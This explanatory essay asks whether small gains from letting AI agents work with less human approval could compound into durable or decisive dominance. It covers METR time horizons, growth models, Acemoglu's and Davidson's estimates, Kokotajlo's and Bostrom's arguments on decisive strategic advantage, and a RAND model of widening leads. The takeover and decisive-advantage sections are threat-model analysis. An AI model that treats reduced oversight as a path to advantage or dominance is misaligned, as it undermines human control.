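# How small advantages from AI autonomy could compound

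## How a small advantage from AI autonomy could grow

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps. For example, it might write some code, run it, read the result and then decide what to do next. Organisations choose how much an agent can do before a person checks its work. Some approve every step, some approve only the risky ones, and some check only the finished work. An organisation's autonomy premium is the extra output, speed or savings it gets by allowing its agents more autonomy than a rival does.

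People disagree about how much a small advantage from AI autonomy matters in the long run. It may give an organisation a lead over its nearest follower in output, capability or time. Some leads compound, meaning they raise their own rate of growth and widen without further outside help. Others shrink as rivals copy the leader or change their own rules. The most extreme case is durable dominance, a lead that rivals cannot close by investing, copying or changing policy within the period that matters.

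### Two firms and one agent

Two hypothetical software firms have the same staff, money and AI agent, and each gives its agent the same 40-step job. Each step takes the agent three minutes. The permissive firm lets the agent run without stopping, and it finishes in two hours. At the cautious firm, a person approves each step. That person has other work, so the agent waits an average of 12 minutes for each answer, and the job takes ten hours.

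The figures are invented, and the fivefold gap overstates the permissive firm's advantage. Suppose one unsupervised run in five goes wrong and has to start again. The permissive firm then needs an average of 1.25 runs, or two and a half hours, for each finished job, and the gap falls to fourfold. If a bad run deletes a customer's records, the losses from one accident could exceed the value of a year of saved hours, making the premium negative. The job is also only part of the firm's work. If it belongs to a project that takes the cautious firm 100 hours, a fourfold speedup on the job cuts the project to 92.5 hours, a saving of 7.5%.

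The cautious firm could stop requiring approvals at any time. If the permissive firm's only advantage is its looser rule, that advantage would then disappear. It would last longer only if the permissive firm had already used the hours it saved to gain something its rival cannot get by changing a rule, such as a large customer base or a better agent of its own.

### How long agents can work alone

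Needing approval at each step is a bigger disadvantage on longer tasks, so the advantage from autonomy depends on how long a task agents can manage. The usual measure is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. On METR's tasks, which are largely software, it doubles about every 3.6 months.

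The 27-hour figure is how long the task would take a human, and the agent may need far less time. Agents fail half their attempts at tasks of that length, which is a high failure rate for a firm that plans to stop checking their work. Equal multiples in task length also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

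The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons' absolute lengths. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as the exact length of a task. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for error in those times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the errors in the human times were as large as the differences between individual testers.

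Real work seems to be harder for AI agents than benchmark tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing OpenAI's own study, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That would put their 50% time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, at a few hours on OpenAI's internal work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares horizons at an 80% success rate and finds that estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The benchmark figures in that comparison are reconstructed, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than the exact ratios.

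Part of the reason is that developers can train a model intensively on work a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, but much less easily on work where success is vague or slow to show. Some of METR's newer tasks call for judgement, such as designing a test for other AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, are "borderline above the bar" on that task. A year earlier, METR rated models "clearly below the bar". For the two firms, this suggests a premium that is large on work a machine can check and small, perhaps negative, on work that only an experienced person can judge, though the boundary between the two is moving quickly.

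### What makes a lead grow

The 7.5% saving is by itself a level effect, meaning that it raises output once but does not change later growth. A growth effect is a lasting increase in the rate at which output or capability grows. Several mechanisms could turn a firm's level effect into a growth effect.

The broadest mechanism is increasing returns, where having more of something makes the next unit more valuable or cheaper. Software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy, so the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. If the permissive firm wins a few extra contracts by delivering faster, it can spread its fixed costs over more customers and undercut the cautious firm on the next contract.

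A flywheel is a loop in which use of a product yields data or revenue that helps improve the product, which brings more use. In the data version, a firm uses records of its agent's work to train a better agent. The permissive firm collects more records, but it may not gain more from this loop, because the cautious firm collects a human verdict on every step and those verdicts may be more useful for training. In the revenue version, a firm spends revenue from sales on engineers or compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models.

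Learning by doing is improvement that comes from experience with production or operation. A team that has run ten thousand agent jobs, for example, knows which kinds go wrong. Economists often model this as a fixed percentage fall in cost each time cumulative output doubles. In that model, experience alone does not widen the gap between firms. If one firm always produces 8% more than another, its cumulative output settles at 8% more and its percentage cost advantage stays constant. The gap widens only if lower costs also win the leading firm a growing share of the work.

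A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others use it or build for it. If outside developers write connections to the permissive firm's product because it has the most customers, newcomers will choose it for those connections, even when a rival's product is better. A small early lead in users can then decide which firm wins the market, unless users can easily run both products.

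Automated research has the shortest feedback loop. A research agent carries out multi-step research tasks, such as writing code and running experiments. When the research is about AI, it can produce a better research agent. This loop exists mainly at companies that build AI. The two software firms buy their agent from such a company, so both benefit when it improves.

### What wears a lead down

Diminishing returns set in when each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. The permissive firm automates the easiest and most valuable jobs first, so the remaining jobs are worth less or go wrong more often when automated. Research also slows once the easy discoveries have been made. Diminishing returns don't necessarily stop a leader, but they slow it while a follower still has easy gains to make.

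Imitation is any way a follower gets the leader's advantage for less than the leader paid. The cautious firm can buy the same tools, hire the permissive firm's engineers or study its product. In AI it can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, or wait for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The cheapest option is to adopt the permissive firm's policy on AI autonomy, which the cautious firm can do without learning any of its secrets.

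Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to turn a new capability into results, given its staff, processes and equipment. If an AI agent drafts ten designs a day but the laboratory can test only one, the other nine wait. A leader's own capacity therefore limits what it gains from more autonomy. A follower's limited capacity can also protect the leader, because a follower that copies the tool may lack the staff and processes to use it.

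### The dispute over decisive advantage

The largest claim for a compounding lead concerns the builders of advanced AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project could get so far ahead that nobody could keep it in check. He called this a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, 2016). This is a far stronger condition than lasting dominance of a market.

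Bostrom argued that whether a lead becomes decisive depends on the speed of the takeoff, the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project to begin it would probably finish before any other started. If it lasts decades, several projects would go through it at the same time, and none would get far enough ahead. A takeoff of months or a few years could have either result. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, two researchers at Oxford, drew the same conclusion about a slow takeoff, because the creators would probably license out copies of their system and competitors would have time to bring alternatives to a similar level.

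In 2008, six years before Bostrom's book, the economist Robin Hanson debated the fast case on the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought that one AI improving its own design could outpace the rest of the world. Hanson doubted this. He expected improvements to come in many pieces from many places and to spread among competitors through trade, copying and leaks. He asked readers to imagine a company, "UberTool", that had found a set of tools good at improving one another, kept them private and planned to grow until it dominated the economy, and he asked whether anyone would invest in it. His nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built computer tools partly to build better ones. Engelbart's ideas, including the mouse, later came into general use.

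In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a decisive advantage could arise even if AI progress were gradual and spread over many projects. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. A country 30 years ahead of all others in the industrial era could plausibly have conquered them. At the faster pace, the equivalent lead would be 0.3 to 3 years, which is an ordinary gap between technology projects. A project that kept its discoveries to itself might hold such a lead for the few years required.

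Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) explains a mistake he found in the last step. He had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. If two identical cars accelerate down a slip road, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows but the gap stays at three seconds. Similarly, if every project hoards everything it finds, the leader's lead in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public work, the follower benefits from that public work too, and the lead in time shrinks. In an invented example, 300 hoarded ideas are a three-year lead over a follower that gains 100 ideas a year, but a lead of less than four months once the follower gains 1,000 a year.

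Kokotajlo wrote, "My original argument was wrong," but he still thought that a single company with about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. He also suspected that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as the technology. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had defended the gradual picture, agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war, but he did not think a smaller entity such as a company could.

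Much of the disagreement is about how much of a leader's progress comes from its own work, and how long it can keep that work private. Hanson thought this private share was small. In Bostrom's fast takeoff, it is nearly all of the progress, because the AI is doing the research. An autonomy premium matters most where it increases the private share. An AI company that uses agents to improve its next model in secret increases that share, at least for a while. A firm that only lets a purchased agent run unattended benefits mostly from progress that its rivals also get.

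Kokotajlo's correction also means that a lead can widen by one measure while it shrinks by another, so each case needs a stated unit. Measured in that unit, a lead grows only if its feedback rate exceeds its erosion rate. The feedback rate is how strongly the lead adds to itself per year, and the erosion rate is how fast imitation, diffusion and saturation shrink it. This applies equally to trading firms, robotaxi fleets, AI laboratories and armies. For example, a lead that adds 20% to itself in a year while rivals take back 30% shrinks by about a tenth.

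## A one-time gain in output versus a lasting gain in growth

If one firm produces 10% more than a rival and both grow at the same rate, it still produces 10% more after 20 years. A difference in growth rates looks smaller at first but matters far more later. If two firms start at the same size and one grows 3% a year while the other grows 2%, the faster firm is 10% larger after about ten years, 22% larger after 20 and nearly twice as large after 70.

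An autonomy premium could be a level effect, like the constant 10%, or a growth effect, like the extra percentage point, and one year's accounts aren't enough to tell which it is.

### How investment enlarges a one-time gain

Even a pure level effect ends up somewhat larger than it began, because people invest part of the extra output. The standard account is the growth model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed independently in 1956. Output (Y) depends on capital such as machines and computers (K), on labour (L) and on productivity (A), which is how much a given amount of capital and labour produces:

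Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

The exponent of one third is capital's share of income. With this exponent, 10% more capital raises output by only about 3%, because the extra machines come without extra workers. Each year people invest a fixed share of output, and a fixed share of the capital wears out.

Suppose productivity rises once, by 10%. Output immediately rises by 10%, and so does investment. Once capital has also grown by 10%, output rises by roughly another 3.3%. Investment out of that gain eventually adds 1.1%, and each later round adds a third as much as the one before. Output ends up about 15% higher in total (1.1 to the power of 1.5 is 1.154), and growth then returns to its old rate. If replacing worn-out capital and keeping up with normal growth takes investment worth 8% of the capital stock each year, half of the gain beyond the initial 10% arrives in about 13 years.

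The higher capital's share, the more investment adds. With a share of one half, the same 10% eventually becomes 21%, and with two thirds it becomes 33%. With nine tenths, output eventually reaches 2.6 times what it would have been, although most of that increase takes more than a century. With a share of one, the rounds of investment never shrink, so the gain grows without limit.

### When output can buy more workers

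Economists call that last case the AK model, because output equals productivity (A) times capital (K). Take an economy that invests 20% of its output and produces 35 cents a year from each dollar of capital. It adds 7% to its capital each year and loses 5% to wear, so it grows at 2%. If productivity rises by 10%, it adds 7.7% and grows at 2.7% from then on. Its output is 26% higher after 20 years than it would have been without the improvement, and 78% higher after 70. In Solow's model, the same one-time improvement would raise growth only temporarily, leaving output at a higher level.

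In today's economy, capital can't multiply like this because machines need people. AI could change that if a firm could turn money into workers by buying compute and running more agents on it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) list this scalable AI workforce first among their reasons growth might speed up about tenfold. Ideas strengthen the effect because any number of workers can use the same idea at once. If researchers and production workers are both machines, doubling all of them more than doubles output, a result derived by the economist Charles Jones. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* quotes this result with a warning that the further a model moves from the conditions it was built to explain, the more likely it is that one of its simplifications has become decisive.

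In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) simulated an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 with and without autonomous AI. Without autonomy, AI is only a tool that makes people more productive. With autonomy, AI agents also work in place of people, and their number rises with the stock of compute, which the economy buys with part of its output. Across 1,000 simulations, growth averaged 2.0% a year with tools alone and 5.8% with agents. By 2045, the economy with agents was on average 3.55 times as large as the one without them.

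A few runs with explosive growth pull that average up. Median growth with agents was 4.6%. Over 20 years, growing at 4.6% instead of 2.0% makes an economy only about 65% larger. In about 2% of the runs, the economy with agents ended up smaller because its agents were inefficient and short of compute. Sytsma assumes that developers have solved the safety problems, the transition costs nothing, and each agent is at least as productive as an average worker. These assumptions favour autonomy, so the results are closer to an upper bound than to a forecast.

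How much supervision agents need determines which rule a real organisation resembles. If ten hours of agent work require one hour of a person's attention, a firm can't get more than ten agent-hours from each hour of staff time, however much compute it buys. Halving the supervision doubles that ceiling, which is a large but one-time gain in output. The ceiling disappears only for work that needs no human attention. Acemoglu, an economist whose estimates appear below, thinks such work is some way off. In August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that AI still needs "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding.

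Tasks that resist automation can also limit a whole economy. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever remains scarce. Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that this can keep growth steady even when automation is nearly complete. Suppose AI did half of all tasks for free and workers moved to the other half. In a simple version of the model with labour alone, and with tasks about as hard to substitute for one another as economists often assume, output would quadruple and growth would then return to its old rate. Jones and Tonetti similarly conclude from US data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that the gains from automation come from machines improving much faster than people do, but that the tasks that still depend on people hold back total output.

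Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that a textbook model can produce explosive growth once capital replaces labour, but they list other conditions that would have to hold. Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy, and AI would have to automate research. People would have to keep spending heavily on the automated goods, and firms would need buyers for their output and reasons to invest. The gains would also have to survive AI-driven cyberattacks. They consider growth of 4–5% a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

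### An equation for the lead

Growth models describe one economy at a time. For two rivals, a single equation captures the main possibilities:

change in the lead per year = premium + (feedback rate − erosion rate) × lead

The lead here is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's. A lead of 0.10 means the leader produces about 10.5% more, 0.20 means 22% more and 0.69 means twice as much. The premium is what autonomy adds to the lead each year, for instance because the leader keeps handing new kinds of work to agents before the follower does. A one-time saving would appear as a starting lead, with a premium of zero afterwards.

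Suppose the premium is 0.05 a year and the two firms start level. The leader's advantage in output then depends on the two rates:

| Time | Erosion exceeds feedback by 0.25 | Equal rates | Feedback exceeds erosion by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 5 years | 15% | 28% | 38% |
| 10 years | 20% | 65% | 136% |
| 20 years | 22% | 172% | 2,340% |

With net erosion of 0.25, the lead stops growing when a year's erosion cancels a year's premium. That happens at a log lead of 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.20, or about 22%. The leader has to keep earning the premium to keep that lead, because without it the lead would halve every 2.8 years.

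With equal rates, the log lead rises by 0.05 a year, which means growing about 5% a year faster than the rival for as long as the premium lasts.

Only the case with net feedback of 0.10 is compounding in the strict sense. In that case, an existing log lead doubles about every seven years even if the premium stops, so a 22% advantage grows to 49% after seven years and 123% after 14.

After one year the three leads differ by less than a percentage point, well within the noise of most business data. Early results from a firm that has adopted agents are therefore little evidence of how its lead will change. Measuring the two rates separately is more informative. This means asking how much of this year's gain came from last year's lead and how quickly rivals have closed similar gaps before.

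The equation also applies to a temporary burst of growth. A firm that grows at 3% while its rival grows at 2% is about 10% ahead after ten years. If both then grow at the same rate and nothing erodes the lead, it stays at 10%. If net erosion is 0.25 from then on, the lead falls to less than 1% after another decade. So a temporary advantage in growth leaves a permanent gap only where the follower can't copy, buy or rediscover what the leader gained.

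In practice, the rates of feedback and erosion change. Feedback may weaken as a market fills up, and erosion may speed up as a larger lead gives rivals more to copy. RAND's model of when a lead in AI widens or closes uses several linked gaps, because a single lead can't represent advantages in compute, algorithms and adoption that affect one another.

### Estimates of a small gain

The best-known case for a small effect is Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the saving times that part's share of the total. For example, if something makes up 5% of spending, cutting its cost by 20% saves 1% overall.

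MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the four numbers behind the estimate. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20% of GDP, firms can profitably automate 23% of those, the average cost saving is 27%, and labour's share of the value is 53.5%. Multiplying them gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn lowered the working paper's figure to about 0.55%.

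Most later estimates are larger. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula, but with 60% of GDP exposed, half of that worth automating and cost savings of 40%, and got 6.8% over ten years. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) extrapolated from experiments with consultants, analysts and managers and reached about 20%. That figure assumes firms automate every exposed task. It also uses a 175% gain in output per worker in place of the cost saving in Acemoglu's formula. A 175% gain is equivalent to a 64% cost saving, and using that instead would lower the result to about 7%.

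Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) give the widest range of estimates in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. In their three scenarios, AI makes US GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher by 2030. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. In the most extreme one, GDP is growing at 15% a year by 2030. Most of this is still a one-time gain in the level of output, which looks like faster growth during the few years it takes to arrive. In their model, a one-time increase in research effort raises the stock of ideas without changing its long-run growth rate. They leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so they call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound.

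So far the measured effects fit the small estimates better. US Federal Reserve staff found small effects on aggregate productivity growth and attributed its recent rise to causes that predate generative AI (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 executives in which about 70% of firms used AI, with little effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three. According to a later revision of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu acknowledged in an October 2026 interview that agentic AI had arrived faster than he expected, but maintained that adoption remained slow.

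### Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson considers a much larger effect in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He imagines a world after artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do both the cognitive and the physical work people do. A country can then spend its output on more labour, which produces more output, and the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. In his simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so the larger of two countries always grows faster.

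Suppose the smaller country starts with growth of 2% a year and the larger one has 10% more output, so it grows at 2.2%. Without trade or copying, the larger country's lead is 18% after 20 years and 83% after 40. After 45 years, its output is 11 times the smaller country's. Almost all of this gap opens in the last five years, when the smaller country's growth rate rises from 10% to 20% a year and the larger one's from 18% to 220%.

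In terms of the gap equation, the feedback rate on a small lead in this model roughly equals the economy's growth rate. At 2% growth, the feedback rate is only 0.02, so erosion of 0.25 a year would quickly shrink the lead. The lead would widen only if growth exceeded roughly 25% a year. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to become the vast majority of the world economy.

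He differs from Acemoglu in assuming that output can buy more labour. Acemoglu's formula adds up savings on an existing set of tasks over ten years, and those savings don't create new workers who produce more savings. Larger inputs to the formula give a larger one-time gain, as the later estimates show, but no inputs give a lead that widens by itself. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes Acemoglu's paper for dismissing AI's effect on research in a single sentence, even though that feedback loop could matter more than everything the paper counts. The criticism is fair if the paper is about AI's whole economic future, but much weaker if it is about the next ten years.

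*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among experts, who disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it will arrive. Faster progress in AI will therefore not settle the disagreement unless it also shows whether machines can replace the last human tasks in production.

### Trade and copying

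Even if output can buy labour, a country's lead may not widen. Countries that trade grow together, so a bloc of all the other countries would outgrow a leader with a quarter of world output. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world GDP to outgrow the rest, and he thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share if it led on AI. It would also have to accept lower output while it replaced essential imports, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

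The objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that followers could copy the leader. They can take chips and robots apart, train models on a leader's outputs, or learn from its announcements what is possible. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign firms build new machines abroad. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson thinks the most likely way to do this is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips. He describes his conclusions as "lightly held".

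In a LessWrong comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader argued that the leader's advantage would erode much more slowly once AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. That would protect discoveries inside a laboratory, but it would do much less to protect the technology in robots or chips sold abroad.

A single company would have a harder time outgrowing the rest of the world. Davidson assumes it has $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and nine months before rivals catch up in AI. Its capital would have to double every month to close that gap in time, but he expects a doubling time of about a year soon after general AI arrives. He has since said that even more capable AI might make monthly doubling more plausible.

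He also describes how a temporary lead could become permanent. A country that was briefly far ahead could claim most of the solar system's energy and materials. Other countries might then be unable to catch up even if they copied all of its technology, because it would already own those resources.

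## RAND's model of when a lead in AI widens or closes

A country can have the best AI models but few firms that use them, or plenty of willing users but too few chips to serve them. The equation for the lead in the previous section combines these strengths and weaknesses into one number. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) instead tracks separate gaps in technology, deployment and hardware between a leading country or bloc and a follower, and works out when each gap widens the others.

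Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. This is the economic counterpart of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but it concerns only income and doesn't imply that the leader can force others to do anything. Like Davidson, Sytsma assumes that artificial general intelligence exists.

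### Three linked gaps

The technology gap (T) compares how capable the two sides' AI systems are. The deployment gap (D) compares how much of the economy's work those systems do, and the hardware gap (H) compares the chips, data centres and energy available to run them. Each gap is again the natural logarithm of a ratio. Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

change in T = φ + λT × T + β × (D or H, whichever is smaller)

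change in D = ξ + ρ × T + λD × D − τ × (D − H, when D is larger)

change in H = ψ + μ × income gap + λH × H

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λT | Erosion of the technology gap if negative, self-reinforcement if positive | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λD | Erosion of the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
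| λH | Erosion of the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Technology gained by learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Deployment gained from better technology | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Hardware gained from higher income | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The first equation uses the smaller of D and H because a country learns only from the AI systems it runs. If it wants to deploy more systems than its hardware can support, it learns nothing from the extra demand.

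The income gap depends on how quickly investment responds. If firms quickly build the factories and machines that better AI makes worthwhile, the gap is T + D, or T + H when hardware is short. If investment is slow, only 70% of that gap appears at first, which delays a widening lead but doesn't prevent it. For example, when T + D is 0.5, the leader's income is 65% higher with fast investment, but only 42% higher at first with slow investment.

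An autonomy premium fits best into ξ, the head start in deployment, because a country that lets AI act with less supervision would deploy it sooner. Sytsma attributes this head start to factors such as organisational capability and regulation. But none of the three head starts affects whether a lead eventually widens or closes. Looser supervision can therefore start a lead, but it can make the lead compound only by changing one of the model's other terms, for instance by increasing what the country learns from each deployment.

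### When hardware is plentiful

Suppose the head starts have ended and there is enough hardware for everything the leader wants to deploy. Better technology then brings more deployment, and more deployment brings better technology. If both gaps erode on their own (λT and λD are negative), the lead widens when

β × ρ > λT × λD

Sytsma's "development flywheel" settings, with β and ρ both at 0.9 and both erosion terms at −0.2, show why. Suppose the deployment gap is 0.10. Learning from deployment adds 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 a year to the technology gap, which grows until erosion offsets this gain at T = 0.45. That technology gap then adds 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 a year to the deployment gap, while erosion removes only 0.02. The deployment gap therefore widens, which widens the technology gap in turn. The condition also predicts this, because βρ is 0.81, far more than the 0.04 product of the erosion terms.

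In this example, each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own, and they widen only because each adds to the other. If λT is positive, the technology gap grows on its own, and the lead widens whatever the values of β and ρ.

Sytsma's "stable gap" settings have a much weaker loop, with β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and all three erosion terms at −0.15. With plentiful hardware, even this lead would widen, because the product of β and ρ (0.08) is more than the product of two erosion terms (0.0225).

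### When hardware runs short

A hardware shortage breaks the loop between technology and deployment. The leader can deploy more only by building more hardware, which it pays for out of its higher income. With fast investment, the lead now widens when

β × μ > λT × (λH + μ)

Reinvestment (μ) appears on both sides. It pays for hardware that the leader learns from, and that hardware also raises income directly, which partly offsets the erosion of the hardware gap.

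In the stable-gap settings, the reinvestment rate μ is 0.05. If the hardware gap is 0.10, learning adds 0.02 a year to the technology gap, which settles at 0.133, so the income gap is 0.233. Reinvestment then adds about 0.012 a year to the hardware gap, but erosion removes 0.015, so the lead shrinks. The condition gives the same result, since 0.010 is less than 0.015.

The table shows both sides of each condition for three of Sytsma's settings. It also shows how fast the lead, measured in logarithms, eventually grows or shrinks, which is found by solving the equations.

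| Settings | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall (weak loops, fast erosion) | 0.005 < 0.0625; halves every 3.9 years | 0.0005 < 0.06; halves every 3.1 years |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225; doubles every 5.2 years | 0.010 < 0.015; halves every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04; doubles every year | 0.09 > 0.02; doubles every 4.5 years |

A lead can close so slowly that it outlasts most plans. The stable-gap lead counts as convergent, but the follower would need about 32 years to halve it. It would also widen instead of closing if μ rose only slightly, from 0.05 to just above 0.064.

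Hardware runs short in the flywheel settings because deployment grows faster than income can pay for new chips. The lead still widens, but much more slowly. It grows about as fast as in Sytsma's "intelligence explosion" settings, where λT is 0.1, the other loops are weak, and the lead doubles about every five years.

### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of a 20-year period, drawing each value at random from the ranges above. The simulations covered fast and slow investment and head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months.

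Between 20% and 24% of the runs converged, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. Just over half (2,024) reached a 100-fold gap in income within 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a gap that large. The remaining 28% of runs also diverged, but so slowly that the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

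A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed the share of runs that converged. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive λT. Another 80 reached it through hardware reinvestment, and only two through the deployment loop alone. In a blog post also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

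The deployment loop does poorly mostly because the leader runs short of hardware. The condition for that loop is easy to meet in the ranges Sytsma used. Even with the fastest erosion allowed, about 65% of random pairs of β and ρ have a large enough product. But the loop soon needs more hardware than the leader has, and the outcome then depends on reinvestment. If the leader could rent as much computing power as it wanted, many more leads would widen through the deployment loop.

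### What the follower could do

Sytsma also simulated two policies that a follower might adopt once the leader's income reached five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supplies it needs to build more computing capacity. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20 in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

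| Policy and strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it. The percentages in the right-hand column are rough because they cover only about 80 runs.

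Denial does badly against self-reinforcing technology partly because Sytsma assumes the policy has a small effect. Even strong denial lowers λT by only 0.06, while the positive values in the simulations average 0.25. In most of those runs, the technology gap therefore still reinforces itself, only slightly more slowly. A policy that cut λT by 0.3 would look much better, but it's unclear how a follower could achieve that in practice.

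Acting earlier helps. In runs with self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if the follower started early. In the blog post *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma says weak early action beat strong late action for both policies and every mechanism. The report's results are less clear-cut. Without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points. And at a fivefold gap, strong denial prevented three times as many extreme outcomes as weak denial.

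These results also raise a problem for the term "decisive". By Sytsma's definition, a follower facing a decisive advantage has no feasible policy that would restore the balance. Strong denial stopped more than 90% of the extreme leads that came from deployment and reinvestment, which means most of those leads weren't decisive, but only if a follower can carry out strong denial. That is in serious doubt, because a country with a fifth of its rival's income would have to control supplies that the rival needs. At present it is the United States, the leader in AI, that restricts China's access to advanced chips.

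### Why the shares are not probabilities

In the simulations, 40–60% of runs reached a 100-fold gap, but those percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. They don't establish that such a gap has about a 50% chance of happening, though the blog post encourages that reading by citing them and saying "Decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions."

λT matters most. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws are positive, and in this model any positive value makes the lead diverge. At most about 38% of runs could therefore have converged, whatever the other parameters were.

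About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive λT, and 78% of those reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, about 5% did. If only 10% of runs had a positive λT, and the rates within each group stayed the same, the overall share reaching a 100-fold gap would fall from 51% to about 13%. The model therefore mainly supports the claim that extreme leads are common if AI research keeps feeding on itself inside the leading country, and uncommon otherwise.

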